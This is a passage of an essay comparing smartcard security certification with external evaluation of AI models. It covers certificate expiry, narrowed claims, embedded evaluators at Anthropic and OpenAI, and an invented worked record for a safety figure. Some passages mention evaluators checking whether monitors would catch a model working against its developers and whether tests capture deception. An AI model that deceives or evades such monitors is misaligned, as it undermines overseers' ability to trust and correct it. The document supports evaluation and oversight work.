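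Certifying an AI judge would divide the work in the same way. A developer would show that it had used the right version, instructions and cut-off score, and would rely on the certificate for the claim that the judge is accurate. But a judge's error rates change with the model it grades, so correct use would have to include reading some of the new model's answers.

### Old evaluations in new products

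An evaluation also gets less reliable with age, because attacks improve. Common Criteria certificates are normally valid for five years. For products built from several certified layers, the German and Dutch schemes also require the oldest certificate to be re-evaluated every 18 months. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues measured the age of the underlying certificates when each new smartcard certificate came out. They found that 1% of Dutch cases broke the 18-month rule, compared with 19% of French and 23% of German ones. In Spain, only 43% of products complied.

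Some of these cases may not be real violations, because the schemes do not publish every re-assessment. French compliance also improved, with only 4% of products from 2020 onwards breaking the rule. Germany showed no such trend. The researchers couldn't explain why the countries differ so much, but the Dutch result suggests that a scheme can enforce an expiry date.

The study found that only 14 of 5,394 products contained a part whose certificate had already been archived when the product was certified. Eight of these were versions of one German network device, the KoCoBox MED+, and the latest was certified almost three years after its smartcard's certificate was archived. Existing products with valid certificates still relied on 268 parts when those parts' certificates were archived, and it took more than a year on average until no valid product relied on the part. The scheme no longer vouches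 for a part once its certificate is archived, but the part isn't necessarily faulty.

Some vendors reacted to a newly discovered flaw by narrowing what the certificate covered and leaving the flaw in place. Janovsky and colleagues accept this for parts that nobody can update, but otherwise find it worrying. They don't say how often it happens. For *sec-certs*, the team had read 25 official updates to certificates of products with vulnerabilities reported after certification. Several updates declared the flaws out of scope and gave the reasons only in a confidential report. One changed only the user guide, to ensure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off.

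An AI developer could narrow a safety claim in the same way. If a model turned out to give harmful help in long conversations, the developer could limit the claim to single messages and keep the 2% figure. This would be honest if the report stated the new limit, but a reader who compared only the two percentages would think nothing had changed.

### Outside examiners at AI companies

The companies' new arrangements differ in what examiners may look at. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs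 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms and had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they have to accept its test results as given.

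Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for the other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

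OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

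Transluce's task comes closest to testing inherited assumptions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff may read selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs, and can try some of their own tests on the same models. They could therefore relabel old answers by hand, much as researchers have done with public judges. But OpenAI decides on requests for further access, so the results may not hold for tests that Transluce never saw. Transluce plans to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

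The terms also bar Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee may learn of a fault that the public does not.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the other evaluators. Apollo Research may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run, and it may look for failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.

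| Examiner | What it may examine | Can it test the tests and safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Probably, given the access |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run, with its monitoring records | Yes, for that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Partly, by asking whether monitors would detect a model working against its developers |
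| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected internal tests and past transcripts | Yes, this is its main task |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The models' internal calculations | Not its main aim |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final model is not enough, because some recent incidents arose much earlier in development. The same argument applies to inherited parts, such as the judge that scores a model's answers. An examiner who gets only the final model can run new tests on it, but can't find out whether the developer's judge missed half of the harmful answers in earlier tests. Embedded evaluation is so new that nobody can yet say how many such faults it will find.

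### What governments ask for as evidence

Three government documents ask AI providers for evidence of this kind: the EU AI Act, which is binding law; NIST's voluntary risk-management framework; and China's national standard GB/T 45654. *Auditing the Audit* interprets all three as asking for reproducible records of what the provider measured, how, and with what uncertainty, but not as requiring any particular academic benchmark.

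On a strict reading, a report that gives 2% without the judge's error rates would fall short, because those errors are part of the uncertainty. A lenient official might accept the usual margin of error for 1,000 requests, which assumes the judge is always right. Good records also don't ensure that someone checked the borrowed parts.

A certification scheme for AI would also need something like the security target. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Apollo's pilot is a step towards such claims, since it starts from four written ones, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". An examiner and a company could still disagree about what would refute that claim.

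### Money, paperwork and speed

Vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky and colleagues call this a conflict of interest that gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. The same laboratory usually does later re-evaluations, and nobody else can repeat its work because its methods are confidential.

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

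Refusing payment makes an evaluator only partly independent. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves its staff and controls its access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's published doubt about the early warning threshold is some evidence that it will disagree in public, but doesn't address the point about authority. Anthropic's chief executive has compared such evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor doesn't need the bank's permission to stay.

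Another complaint is that certification gives more weight to paperwork than to attack testing. Common Criteria focuses on how a vendor develops its product, on the theory that a good process usually produces a secure product. Janovsky and colleagues found that, among certified products other than smartcards, those with higher assurance levels tended to have publicly reported vulnerabilities of lower average severity (rank correlation −0.28), but hardly fewer of them (−0.02).

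For individual requirements, the correlation with severity was −0.34 for vulnerability testing and −0.35 for tracking product versions and components, which is mostly paperwork. Products that meet one strict requirement usually meet the others too, and different types of product get different levels, so this doesn't prove that paperwork works as well as testing. But it is a reason not to dismiss careful records as a formality.

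Cost and delay are bigger obstacles for AI. A certificate that takes a year would often arrive after the developer had replaced the model. Even for ordinary products, any significant update leads to another formal evaluation, which makes faulty parts harder to replace. Formal evaluation would suit the parts that change slowly and have many users, such as an evaluation harness or a method for writing test items.

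The best argument for certificates is that they make it easier to trace a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues built a program that links public vulnerability reports to certificates. It connected 16 certificates directly to the ROCA vulnerability and found another 119 that referred to those. The researchers who found a later flaw in the chip inside Google's Titan security key had spent half a day to a day looking for similar products. With the program, the search took 15 minutes and turned up 15 more certificates that might be affected, though Janovsky's team had the advantage of knowing what to look for.

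Following references between certificates would not have warned Estonia about the ROCA flaw. In June 2017 an Austrian memo to EU governments named two products with the flaw. References lead from these products to two Infineon chips and then to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's identity card is not among them because it used a different certified chip with the same library. To find the card, someone would have had to search for every chip with that version of the library, which the memo did not name. The Estonian government got the information only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

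A customer at the end of a long supply chain also depends on every company in between to pass on warnings about flaws such as EUCLEAK. Roche asked the German news site heise online whether other products certified by BSI had the flaw, and heise asked BSI. The agency replied that it had issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software, and that manufacturers who build certified parts into their products inform their own customers where necessary.

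### A record for the 2% claim

A short record could add the useful parts of certification to the first section's invented report, in which a judge flagged 20 of 1,000 answers as harmful help. The details below are also invented.

| Part and version | Who tested it, and on what | When the test expires | Who is told if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests: set 2.1, with a published hash | An outside laboratory read all 1,000, looking for harmless requests and near-copies | June 1, 2027, or earlier if the developer trains on the set | All registered users of the set |
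| Judge: exact model, instructions and cut-off | The evaluator's staff read 320 answers from this model | When the judge or the model changes | All registered users of the judge |
| Harness: release 4.0, with exact package versions | The evaluator planted ten crashes, and the harness reported all ten | At the next update | All registered users of the harness |
| Model: build 7, with the consumer system prompt | The evaluator ran the full test five times and got 1.8% to 2.2% | When the developer changes the build or the prompt | The developer's customers |
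| Attack: none, each request sent once | Nobody tested whether users give up after one try | No test to expire | Readers, in the claim itself |
| Guard model: switched off | Nobody | No test to expire | Readers, in the claim itself |

To check the judge, the staff read all 20 flagged answers and 300 of the other 980, chosen at random. They considered 15 of the 20 harmful and none of the 300. If nine of the 980 had been harmful, a sample of 300 would have missed them all less than 4% of the time. The true number of harmful answers to these requests is therefore probably between 15 and 23, or 1.5% to 2.3%. At about a minute per answer, testing this inherited assumption would have taken about five hours.

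The last two rows are still untested, but a reader can now see that. The evaluator could also attach a rollout card with the saved runs.

Most of the tests expire when something changes, because 18 months is too long for a model that the developer may update next week. The whole claim expires as soon as any test does. If the developer rewrites the system prompt in January, the evaluator has to rerun the model and read a new sample of answers, but the laboratory's work on the requests remains valid until June. If the developer narrows the claim, for example by dropping all requests about cyberattacks, the old version stays in the record with the reason for the change.

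Suppose another group discovers in February that the judge misses harmful instructions in tables. The judge's maintainer warns every registered user and names the exact version, a detail the Austrian memo lacked. The evaluator runs the repaired judge on the 1,000 saved answers and gets ten new flags. Her staff read the flagged answers and find six harmful, which brings the confirmed total to 21. She corrects the record and sends the new figure to the developer, who passes it on to the customers relying on the old one.
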